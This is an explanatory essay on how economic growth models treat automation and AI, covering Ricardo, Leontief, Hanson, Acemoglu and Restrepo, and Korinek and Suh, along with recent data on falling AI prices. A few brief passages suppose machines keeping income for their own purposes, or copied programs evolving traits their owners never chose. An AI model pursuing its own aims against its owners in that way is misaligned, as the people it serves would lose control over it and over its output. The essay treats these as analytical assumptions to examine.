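# Fixed goals and fixed capabilities in long-run economic models of automation

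## What standard models of automation assume about machines

A long-run model of automation is a small set of equations that describes how output, wages and the division of income change over decades as machines take over work that people used to do. It leaves out recessions, strikes and the months a dismissed worker spends looking for another job. It includes a few economy-wide quantities, such as the number of workers, the stock of machines and the productivity of each, and the economist solves for where they settle or how fast they grow.

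Most of these models treat a machine as equipment. This involves three assumptions, and an economist can drop any of them while keeping the others. Under the fixed-goal assumption, machines have no aims of their own and always serve their owners' aims. Under the static-capability assumption, machines' capabilities are constant or change only on a schedule set outside the model. Under the human-parity assumption, a machine in a job is worth a fixed number of human workers, and machines do only tasks that humans can do.

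### Output, wages and shares

A standard model of automation is built around a production function, a formula that gives total output from the amounts of labour, capital and other inputs. In the simplest version, Y = F(K, L), output Y depends on the stock of capital K (machines, buildings, tools) and the amount of labour L. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys the standard models in terms of their production functions, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published a revised version in 2026.

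The formula usually comes with two assumptions: doubling every input doubles output, and each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. A firm that pays a worker less than her marginal product loses her to a competitor, and a firm that pays her more has reason to lay her off. As Trammell and Korinek point out, wages and payments to owners of capital then add up to exactly total output. The labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to human workers, has stayed near two thirds in the developed world for a long time.

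Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in an edition for non-economists, illustrate perfect complements with left and right shoes, or bicycle frames and wheels, where a third wheel is worth nothing without a second frame. Most pairs of inputs fall between perfect complements and perfect substitutes, and the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below one, an input that becomes more plentiful earns a smaller share of income, because its price falls proportionally more than its quantity rises. If it is above one, the input earns a larger share. Estimates for capital and labour today are mostly one or below, so adding more ordinary machines does not reduce workers' share of national income. Much of the economics of advanced AI depends on whether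 this elasticity will rise.

A quantity is exogenous if the economist sets it outside the model, and endogenous if the model determines it. In an exogenous growth model, for instance, each worker becomes about 2% more productive every year, and the model doesn't include the cause. An endogenous growth model has an equation for the research that makes workers more productive, and that research uses people and money that could have gone to other things.

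### A lifter and a planner

Suppose a product sells for $60 and takes an hour of lifting and an hour of planning, and neither is useful without the other. A machine does the lifting for $20 an hour and a person does the planning. That leaves $40, and the planner can earn up to that much for the hour if firms compete hard enough for planners.

When the cost of the lifting machine falls to $10 an hour, the planner can earn up to $50. She plans no faster or better than before, but the other half of the job costs less and planning is scarce. Automation here complements her labor, which is roughly how economists explain two centuries of rising wages.

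Then someone builds a machine that does the planning for $15 an hour. No firm will pay a person more than that for the same work, so the most a planner can earn drops from $50 an hour to $15. The product now costs $25 to make. The other $35 goes to the firm's owners, or to its customers if competition lowers the price.

Her skill was the same throughout. Her wage rose while machines could do only the other task and fell once they could do hers.

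### Where each assumption sits in the equations

The fixed-goal assumption appears in how the models assign the machine's income. The lifting machine's $10 and the planning machine's $15 go to whoever owns the machines. In the formal version, Trammell and Korinek define the capital share as the fraction of output that "accrues to the owners of capital". The labour share and the capital share sum to one, so all output goes to either workers or owners of capital.

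The assumption that humans receive all the income from machines matters more as machines multiply. Suppose machines can replace workers perfectly, so total output is the sum of what people and machines make. If people make 90 and machines make 10, the labour share is 90%. If machines multiply until they make 910 while people still make 90, the labour share falls to 9%, but total human income rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. Human income rises this much only because the economist assigned the 910 to human owners. If machines kept some of it for their own purposes, human income would be smaller than output, and the standard equations have no term for the difference.

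The assumption holds even for self-replicating machines. In one of the survey's equations, the stock of machines, K, grows by sAK − dK a year, where A is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, d is the rate at which machines wear out, and s is the fraction of output that goes into new ones. The savers who own the machines choose s, so they decide how much of the machines' capacity to copy themselves is used.

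The static-capability assumption concerns which tasks machines can do. In a task-based model, output is made from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. The tasks are numbered from 0 to 1, with a point b somewhere between. Either a machine or a person can do the tasks up to b, but only a person can do those beyond it. In the story above, lifting was below b from the start, and planning was above it until b moved one day without explanation.

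The human-parity assumption sits in a plus sign. Trammell and Korinek write one version of the production function as

Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1 − α)

Here A is general productivity, and α is the weight of equipment in production. A fraction z of the capital is ordinary equipment, and the rest is robots that do what workers do. The second bracket adds robots to people, counting each unit of robot capital as θ workers. With θ = 0.5, an economy with 100 workers and 40 units of robot capital has a workforce of 120, all of whom firms treat as interchangeable. In the task list, the output of any task below b is likewise the sum of the machines and people working on it.

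Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of such robots to immigration. Newcomers with the same mix of skills as the natives leave wages where they were, once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. Newcomers with a different mix raise the natives' total wage bill, though natives in the occupations where the newcomers are strongest may lose. (All of this supposes that land and other natural resources do not run short.)

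The model is restrictive because it holds θ fixed and ends the list of tasks where human ability ends. A different value of θ would not change the reasoning. If the planning machine did three hours' worth of planning in one hour, the ceiling on the planner's wage would be $5 instead of $15. Trammell and Korinek argue for ending the list there because people have a finite set of mental and physical capabilities, and once machines can replicate all of them, they can also do any new job that people might invent for themselves. This is a good argument about when human work stops being scarce, but it doesn't address what machines might do that no person could.

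### Four ways to treat capability

Economists have four ways to treat what machines can do, and the planning machine shows how they differ.

A model can hold capability constant, so that a machine that plans for $15 an hour either always exists or never does. In the robot equation above, full automation arrives even if θ never changes. Wages rise as the economy grows, while a robot that does one worker's job still costs 1/θ units of output, so the robot eventually becomes cheaper than the worker. With α at one third and θ at 0.5, firms start to build robots once there is more than one unit of capital per worker.

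Capability can also rise on a schedule set outside the model. The economist assumes that the planning machine arrives in, say, 2030, and works out the consequences. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) takes modest, substantial and extreme paths for AI capabilities up to 2030 and derives the paths of GDP, the labour share, wages and unemployment from each. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task models, discussed later, move the point b similarly. The static-capability assumption covers these cases as well as those with constant capability, because nothing firms or households do in the model speeds up or delays the machine's arrival.

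In a more ambitious treatment, the economy produces the capability. Firms that pay planners $50 an hour have a reason to fund research into planning machines, and the profits from the lifting machines can pay for it. How soon the machine arrives then depends on wages, savings and the difficulty of the research. Davidson and colleagues, in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, argue that models of AI progress need this, since computing power and software both result from investment and research effort. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A model with an outside schedule can reproduce that rate, but it can't be used to predict how the rate would change if research budgets doubled.

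Finally, selection among machines can shape their capabilities. Suppose there are many slightly different planning programs, and their owners copy the ones that earn more than they cost to run and delete the others. After enough rounds, the typical program has whatever traits led to its being copied, whether or not anybody asked for them. This does not happen to the self-replicating machines in the standard models, because every copy is identical. Selection also casts doubt on the fixed-goal assumption, since the traits that help a program spread will often be ones its owner likes, but need not be.

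### Why economists simplify

Standard models treat machines as capital partly because this keeps the models tractable. One number, K, represents all the machines, and another, b or θ, represents what they can do. To model a machine with aims, an economist has to specify what those aims are, what the machine may own, how it bargains and what it does with its income. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points to recent work by Perrier in which AI systems may be delegates, strategic actors, manipulators of people's choices or possible welfare subjects, as well as tools. Each of those roles would need its own equations, and there is little data yet for estimating any of them.

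The historical record also helps explain why standard models treat machines' goals as fixed. Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1957 that industrial economies had grown at a roughly constant rate per head, with a roughly constant labour share, and growth theorists have mostly built models to fit those two facts. The machines used in those economies, such as looms, tractors and computers, had owners and did not decide what to do with the proceeds, so the fixed-goal assumption was accurate for that period. But a model can fit two centuries of data on such machines very well without showing when the assumption stops being true.

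Even with all three simplifications, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically and push the labour share towards zero, while wages could rise or fall. Drastic forecasts therefore don't require looser assumptions. The better reason to loosen them is that the standard models assume, without explaining why, that machines get better and that the income from them keeps going to people.

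### Ricardo's machine and Leontief's horses

Doubts about machines and wages predate growth theory. The English economist David Ricardo had long held that labour-saving machinery benefits every class, but in 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had been wrong about labourers. He imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and implements and £13,000 goes on wages. The workers produce £15,000 of food and necessaries a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year the capitalist sets half of them to building a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and food worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he still has £20,000 in capital, but only £5,500 of it is available for next year's wages, less than half the original £13,000.

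Ricardo qualified this heavily. His argument assumed a sudden invention, but he noted that real inventions come gradually. He added that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, and that a state that discouraged machinery would only drive capital abroad. He also wrote that machinery and labour compete constantly, and that "the former can frequently not be employed until labour rises", meaning until wages rise. The robot equation follows the same logic two centuries later. Ricardo's machine is a plain tool that serves its owner perfectly, so the harm to workers does not depend on machines having aims of their own.

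In Ricardo's second example, a farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would support horses that bring in a bigger crop, so he replaces those fifty men with horses. Horses fit the idea of a tool less easily than looms do, because they eat. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), generalized this, arguing that machinery can lower wages if it consumes goods that labourers would otherwise have consumed, and consumes more of them than it produces. Later economists mostly dropped the point. Korinek, who questions the usual contrast between humans as agents and machines as objects, has since built a model around what machines consume.

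In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, compares workers to horses. He starts with a warning about statistics. Dividing the harvest by the falling number of horses on farms makes horses seem more productive every year, until tractors have replaced the last of them. Similarly, a million long-distance calls once required several thousand telephone operators, then several hundred, then a few dozen. Output per worker can rise sharply while the worker's marginal product, which sets the wage in a production function, collapses.

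In his chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), Leontief argued that lower wages can delay a worker's replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. The delay is temporary, he argued, because tractors keep improving and rations can shrink only so far. This is a strong objection to assuming fixed capabilities, because any wage at which people can compete with today's machines may be too high next year. Leontief also rejected the idea that machines can do only what humans can do, since computers, like bulldozers, were already doing things that no human could.

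Trammell and Korinek are less sure about the comparison with horses. They note that total real spending on horses has risen and fallen since the motor car arrived but has never approached zero, and that people may likewise go on paying other people for childcare, sport or religious services. This is a fair correction, although spending on horses doesn't measure what the horses receive. Leontief's own answer was political. He proposed shorter working hours and transfers, reasoning that people can think and vote, so they can claim income that the market would not pay them. That remedy works only as long as the machines' income belongs to someone voters can tax.

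Leontief did leave people one thing that machines seemed unable to replace, creative imagination. So he, too, divided tasks into those machines could do and those they couldn't, and he gave no reason why that division should last.

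## Hanson's model of machines that match human workers and multiply on demand

The economist Robin Hanson used ordinary growth theory in *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001) to work out what would happen to growth and wages if the division did not last and computers became cheap and capable enough to do every job a person does. He described these machines as "uploads or AIs" in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), his announcement of the paper's first version.

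An upload is a computer simulation of the connections between neurons in a particular person's brain. If the simulation is accurate enough, it can do any mental work the person could, and with a good artificial body it can do the physical work too. Hanson had been writing about uploads since 1994, and they help explain two features of his model. A machine counts as exactly one worker, which is natural if the machine is a copy of a worker. The machine population, meaning the number of machines able to do a worker's job, can grow as fast as investors will pay for it, since another copy needs only another computer. The model doesn't depend on uploads, though, and applies to any machine that can do a person's job.

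### The equations

The simplest version starts from the production function

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, in which Hanson includes education as well as factories and roads. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Ordinary computers complement people in this formula.

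Hanson writes total labour as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people. An investor can therefore use a new computer either in M, where it raises wages, or in U, where it competes with people for wages.

The exponents sum to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Most of the models in Trammell and Korinek's survey assume that output exactly doubles. Hanson chose the weaker assumption to prevent growth from accelerating without limit and to keep his estimates conservative. He also assumes that the price of a computer, P, falls at a steady rate that nothing in the model affects, and that investors can instantly turn output into computers or any other capital.

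### When a machine worker pays for itself

A computer that loses value quickly has to earn a lot while it is new. If the interest rate is I and computer prices fall at rate p, a computer with price P must earn (I + p) × P a year to be worth buying, which covers the interest on its price plus the value it loses. With interest at 10% and prices halving every two years (a continuous rate of about 35%), a $100,000 computer must earn about $45,000 a year.

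Suppose a machine worker costs $1 million. It has to earn almost $450,000 a year to be worth building, so nobody builds one to do a job that pays $50,000. But its price keeps halving, which lowers the amount it has to earn, while wages rise with output per person, at close to 3% a year on Hanson's numbers. After about six years, the required earnings fall to the level of the wage, at roughly $59,000. Investors then build machine workers until a computer earns the same in U as in M.

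### From 4.3% to 45% growth

Write g for the growth rate of output, a for that of technology and n for that of the human population. Because the inputs multiply each other, their growth rates add:

g = a + α × (growth of L) + β × (growth of K) + γ × (growth of M)

Steady growth at a constant interest rate requires other capital to grow as fast as output, so K grows at g. Computers are also getting cheaper, so M grows faster, at g + p. Before the switch, labour grows only as fast as the human population. Putting these rates in and collecting the terms in g gives

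g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

After the switch, investors keep the pay of machine workers equal to the earnings of ordinary computers, so labour also grows at g + p. The formula becomes

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Human population growth has dropped out of it.

Hanson sets α at .25, β at .5 and γ at .02. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1%, and computer prices halve every two years. Before the switch, the formula gives .0207 divided by .48, which is 4.3% a year. Output doubles every 16 years, a familiar pace, and ordinary computers account for about 40% of technological progress. After the switch, it gives .1036 divided by .23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. (These are continuous rates. Output after one full year at 45% is 57% larger.)

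The tenfold jump comes from a fivefold increase in the top of the fraction and a halving of the bottom. The top rises because falling computer prices now matter for 27% of production, up from the 2% that computers did before. The bottom falls because investors can now buy workers with output, so extra output leads to more workers, who produce more output.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the shares. If Hanson raises all three by 20% and lowers the growth of technology to keep the old growth rate unchanged, output doubles in less than six months after the switch instead of 18. The exponents then add up to .924 instead of .77, which leaves a denominator of only .076. If they added up to one, the denominator would be zero and no steady growth rate would exist.

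Hanson expected readers to find 45% growth hard to believe, so he pointed to his own projection from the history of world growth. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he warned that the uncertainty was large. The world economy has not started growing that fast. This counts against the projection more than against the model, which does not specify when growth would speed up.

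### Falling wages and rising incomes

After the switch, machine pay caps every wage, as it capped the planner's. A machine has to earn an amount proportional to its price, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. A rapid rise in interest rates would temporarily slow the fall in wages by making machines more expensive to finance.

Income per machine falls too. With output growing at 45% a year and pay per worker falling at 35%, the total workforce grows at 80% a year in continuous terms, more than doubling annually. Because the workforce grows faster than output, output per worker falls as quickly as wages do. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, the population grows until each member gets only what it needs to maintain and replace itself. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if a machine needs less.

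Human income can still rise, because people can also earn income from capital. Consider two people who each earn $50,000 a year in wages on the day of the switch. One owns nothing, and the other also gets $10,000 a year from capital. This capital income grows in line with output, and the owner keeps the same fraction of all capital from then on. Two years later, both wages are $25,000 and the capital brings in about $25,000, so even the owner has less income than at the start. After four years, both wages are $12,500, but the capital brings in about $61,000, so the owner's income is more than $73,000 a year.

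Hanson assumes the fixed fraction rather than deriving it. The fraction is also an average across humanity, so it could hold even if most people owned very little.

Some buyers may insist on being served by a person, perhaps for status. If these human-only jobs keep a share of .05, growth slows modestly, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18. But wages then rise by about a third each year instead of falling, because they are a fixed share of fast-growing output. A sudden fall in the human share from .25 to .05 would first cut wages by four fifths, and they would take five or six years to recover. Whether wages eventually collapse or soar therefore depends on how much people will pay for human service, which is a matter of taste and has little to do with what machines can do.

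### Jobs that change hands one at a time

It's unrealistic for machines to become able to do every job on the same day. In his second version, Hanson uses a list of jobs, like the task list in the standard models, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs below a border b, and people do the rest. If people's advantage in a job is 5, one person does the work of five computers. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up.

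In Hanson's model, every job complements all the others. The human wage is proportional to (1 − b) × Y/H, where 1 − b is the share of job types that people still do and Y/H is output per person. Suppose output per person is 100 and people do 90% of job types, so the wage is 90. If output per person doubles while people's share falls to 60%, the wage rises to 120. If output per person then reaches 1,000 but people's share falls to 5%, the wage falls to 50. Wages could therefore collapse in the future even though they have risen for two centuries.

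The collapse isn't certain even in this model. The human wage also equals a computer's earnings times the human advantage in the border job. Because a computer's earnings keep falling, wages can rise only while the border moves into jobs where people have an ever larger advantage. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, but they can keep rising if it has no limit and climbs steeply enough. We can't tell which case holds from the jobs computers already do, because the outcome depends on people's advantage in the last jobs to be automated.

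In Hanson's model, computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. He assumes that the human advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22% a year. If output per person grew at the old rate of under 3% a year, the change would take about six years by the same equation.

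A third version separates hardware from software, and education from raw labour. Only hardware gets cheaper quickly, while software costs as much to make as any other capital. Growth and wages still follow the same pattern. Hanson notes that cheaper software would have a similar effect to a shrinking human advantage, which matters for the evidence on prices below.

### Technology that improves with experience

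In all these versions, technology improves on a schedule set outside the model. Hanson also tries a simple learning-by-doing rule, in which economic activity improves technology. General technology rises with cumulative output raised to the power φ = .23, so doubling cumulative output improves technology by about 17%. Computer prices fall with the cumulative amount of computer capital used, raised to the power ψ = .89, so doubling that amount cuts prices by about 46%. Hanson chose the two exponents to reproduce the earlier rates, with output doubling every 16 years and computer prices halving every two.

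With this rule the steady growth rate is

g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

where α is now the share of jobs that people keep and γ the share that computers do. At the starting shares of .25 and .02, the bottom of the fraction is .088. If computers take over less than one hundredth more of production, so that the human share is .241, the bottom shrinks to .006. Output then doubles every 13 months by Hanson's figure, though the rounded parameters he prints give nearer 15. With an outside schedule, the same small change shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14.

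At a human share of .24 the bottom of the fraction is negative, and there is no steady growth path. Growth just keeps accelerating.

This result is less alarming than it looks because it depends on dividing by 1 − ψ, which is .11. That multiplies the effect of each percentage point of production that shifts to computers by about nine, and Hanson chose ψ to fit a price trend that may have had causes other than experience. He treated the exercise as a demonstration and returned to schedules set outside the model. Later growth models replace his rule by modeling research explicitly.

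### What has happened to the price of AI

The main input to Hanson's model is the rate at which computers get cheaper, and researchers now have data on it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined archived prices with test results to find the cost of reaching a given score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year for the models that offered the best value. The yearly factor was 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The software engineering estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall at all.

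Their breakdown has hardware costs falling by 30% a year, close to the 29% implied by Hanson's assumption that they halve every two years. Hanson left out software, where better algorithms cut costs by a further factor of about three each year. Stronger competition among sellers seems to account for some of the rest of the decline.

Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Its later report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average at a factor of 13 a year since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats an example from that report that is far above that average. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in mid-2026, or by a factor of about 80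 a year. The fall also seems to slow with time. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish press account of the Epoch study, prices fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later, which is still almost fivefold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. In Zhu's quality-adjusted index for the whole market, the price per token (the small chunk of text by which providers charge) fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The index didn't fall in the last seven months of that period, and the data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell.

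These results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu tracks the list prices of all the models on sale, whereas Roodman and Gundlach and colleagues look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Hanson's investor would also buy the cheapest machine that can do the job, so the larger numbers suit his formula better. However, in six of the nine benchmarks that allowed a check, Zhu found signs consistent with models having seen test questions in training. A cheap model that has seen the questions can match an expensive one's score without matching its ability.

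Here is what the formula for growth after the switch gives with each rate, and what happens to a wage of $50,000.

| Fall in price | Estimate from | Output doubles every | Wage one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every two years | Hanson | 18 months | $35,000 |
| 40% a year | Zhu | 13 months | $30,000 |
| 5 times a year | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 4 months | $10,000 |
| 10 times a year | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 3 months | $5,000 |
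| 13 times a year | Roodman | under 3 months | $3,800 |

The formula for growth before the switch offers a check on these figures. With a fivefold yearly fall in costs in place of Hanson's rate, it gives growth of almost 10% a year in today's economy, far above actual growth. This is probably both because AI makes up much less of production than the .02 Hanson gave to computers and because the cost of a test score is a poor proxy for the cost of useful work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* records that investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, but that measures spending on new equipment rather than AI's share of production.

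However, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models on these tests rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. So although a capability gets cheap quickly once it exists, the first machine able to do a new job may be very expensive.

### Capital that takes no time to build

If machine prices fall fivefold a year, output doubles in a little over four months and grows almost sevenfold in a year. In Hanson's model, other capital has to grow as fast as output, so the stock of factories, roads and power stations also grows almost sevenfold. The workforce, nearly all of it machines, grows about 35-fold. If a power station took two years to build, the economy would be about 48 times as large when it was finished as when work began.

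Hanson acknowledges that capital in his model appears instantly and never wears out. This assumption is a stretch at an 18-month doubling time, and at four months the result depends mostly on it. The fivefold figure is therefore best read as a sign that, with prices falling this fast, the price of machines no longer limits growth. Growth is then limited by how quickly people and machines can put up buildings and make chips, which the model has no equation for.

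Demand also doesn't affect the price of computers in the model, which falls on a fixed schedule. By contrast, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. It also found that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so very fast growth in one kind of capital is possible. But these two companies draw money, chips and electricity from a much larger economy, which an entire economy cannot do.

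### What the model keeps fixed

Hanson loosens the static-capability assumption only in the learning-by-doing variant, and only slightly. He keeps human parity throughout. In the simplest version, one machine equals one worker in every job. In the version with many jobs, the number of workers a machine equals varies by job, but the jobs are the ones people do now, and Hanson acknowledges that he hasn't considered new kinds.

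Present systems look more like Hanson's line of jobs, with the border between machine and human jobs some way along it, than like a stock of complete workers. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. On those tasks, machines cost far less than the price at which Hanson's investor would switch. In Epoch AI's example, an hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 in an engineer's wages might cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. On other tasks, machines can't replace a person at any price. When Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own work in late 2026, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

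The model also gives the same results whoever owns the machines. Hanson allows an investor to own a machine and collect its wages, or an autonomous machine to borrow the cost of its own creation and repay it from its earnings. Competition among investors pushes machine wages down until a machine's lifetime earnings, discounted at the interest rate, equal the cost of building it. An indebted machine therefore pays out everything it earns, as an owned one does. Hanson discusses consumption per machine and what a machine needs to subsist, but his spending equation has a single consumption term that doesn't separate what machines use from what people use. Korinek's later model separates the two.

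## Task models in which the limit of automation moves on a fixed schedule

In Hanson's version with many jobs, computers take over jobs in order from a list that never gets longer. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between man and machine*, let the list change. Researchers in their model can automate an old task or invent a new one, and people start out better than machines at every new task.

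### New tasks and the labour share

At any time the economy uses a fixed number of tasks, because each new one replaces the oldest. In the simplest case, every task takes the same share of spending, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose machines do 40 of 100 tasks and people do the other 60. Researchers automate ten more, and the labour share drops from 60% to 50%. Then they invent ten new tasks, which replace the ten oldest, all done by machines. People do the new tasks, so the labour share returns to 60%. It can stay near there indefinitely, even though machines eventually take over every new task.

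Profits might lead firms to invent new tasks as fast as existing ones are automated. Automation raises productivity by more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what it produces. Firms can then earn more from new tasks that use labour, so they put more research into creating them. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that this incentive is not guaranteed to be strong enough for invention to keep pace with automation.

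The labour share recovers only if machines cannot do the new tasks for some time after their invention. If machines can do the ten new tasks as soon as they are invented, the labour share does not recover after a round of automation, and people run out of tasks after six rounds. If people keep half of the new tasks, they run out after twelve. Cheap labour still encourages firms to invent tasks, but the machine's cost caps the wage for doing them, as it did for the planner.

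The assumption of a fixed schedule fits the past fairly well. Engineers have mostly had to design machines for particular tasks, which takes time and is worthwhile only once the task is common. An AI system that could learn a new task from a written description would remove most of that delay.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a different reason for doubt, which is that new jobs may be made up of things people already do. They use AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task humans can. They split work into pieces much smaller than an occupation. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. Prompt engineering involves drafting requests, reading the results and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. This supports Trammell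 and Korinek's view that machines with every human ability could also do any new job, provided that fitting the pieces together takes no extra work or is itself one of the pieces.

### Tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh order these small tasks by complexity, i, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity up to i. An automation index, I, marks the most complex task that machines can do, and it grows at a constant rate g that nothing in the model affects:

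I = I0 × e^(gt)

Below I, one unit of capital does the work of one worker. Above I, capital can do nothing.

Whether people run out of work depends on how tasks are distributed by complexity. If complexity has no upper limit, the share of tasks left to people is I^(−λ), where I is the limit of automation and λ measures how quickly tasks thin out as complexity rises. When I grows at rate g, this share shrinks at the constant rate λg and never reaches zero. Korinek and Suh think it likely that human tasks do have a maximum complexity, because the brain's computing power is finite. In that case, I passes the maximum on a definite date, after which no task remains that only people can do.

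In the unbounded scenario, machines can do 60.8% of tasks at the start and λg is 0.01. The share of tasks that only people can do therefore falls from 39.2% to 24% after 50 years, 14% after 100 and 5% after 200. If I doubles every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, this pace requires a λ of about 0.029, which means each doubling automates 2% of the tasks people still have. But the computing power used to train the largest AI systems has doubled about every six months. If I grew that fast with the same λ, people's share would fall to 14% in 25 years instead of 100.

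The unbounded case fits poorly with Korinek and Suh's reply to Acemoglu and Restrepo. If all work consists of basic brain functions and the brain is finite, the list of tasks should have an end. A tail of human tasks that never runs out is easier to defend as work that society refuses to automate. Korinek and Suh also suggest this, giving priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

### The race between automation and capital

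Tasks in this model are complements, so automating one makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as cheaper lifting made the planner's work more valuable. But people also crowd into those tasks, which makes workers less scarce there.

Korinek and Suh set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, so their production function becomes

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is now the share of tasks that machines can do. They set A at 0.5, labour at 1 and capital at 4.6. At the start this gives output of 2.14, a wage of 1.40 and a labour share of 66%.

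With capital fixed at 4.6, further automation lowers the wage, because the wage peaks when machines can do 58% of tasks and the economy has just passed that point. The wage stops falling when machines can do 82% of tasks. By then labour is so plentiful in the remaining tasks that an extra worker adds no more than an extra unit of capital, and both earn A, which is 0.50. More capital postpones this point. The table gives the wage without new capital and the amount of capital that would keep the wage at its starting level.

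| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Capital needed to keep the wage at 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 16 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | no amount is enough |

Towards the end, capital has to double each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and saving. With a discount rate of 4%, depreciation of 10% and a standard degree of aversion to risk, households in the model can keep capital growing at up to 18% a year. These are the long-run results in the unbounded case for different speeds of automation, all as continuous rates:

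| Fall in people's share of tasks each year (λg) | Tasks left to people after 20 years | Growth of wages | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 4% | 12% | 18% |
| 15% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 25% | 0.3% | none (wage falls to 0.50) | 18% |

Wages grow fastest when automation runs nine times as fast as in Korinek and Suh's ordinary scenario, so in this model quick automation is not bad for workers in itself. The trouble starts when it outruns saving. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow but more slowly than output, so the labour share goes to zero. (Korinek and Suh's proposition has it going to one in this range, which looks like a slip.)

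The 18% is hard to take literally, because households have to save 56% of output to sustain it and capital takes no time to build, as in Hanson's model.

### Four paths for wages and output

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with these parameters. In the business-as-usual scenario, where λg is 0.01, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow almost as fast, much as in rich countries over the past century.

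In the baseline AGI scenario, the set of tasks is finite and machines can do all of them after 20 years. The share of tasks left to people falls by about two percentage points a year. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything. In the aggressive scenario, which takes five years, the share falls by about eight points a year and wages collapse after about three years. In both, the wage ends at 0.50, roughly a third of its starting level, and stays there while output grows by 18% a year. The 20-year and five-year timelines are assumptions based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

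The last scenario mixes the two kinds of distribution. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but an endless tail of hard ones remains. Wages first collapse to 0.50, but households keep adding capital, and around the ninth year labour becomes scarce again and wages start to rise. Wages can therefore collapse even while people still have work to do.

Korinek and Suh prove that, for any household with standard preferences, more saving can't keep wages up once machines can do every task. Wages do better in their unbounded case, but that result is sensitive to adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If the resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years. After about 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though people still have tasks that no machine can do. Automation continues, but capital stops growing because each new machine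 has less of the fixed resource to work with.

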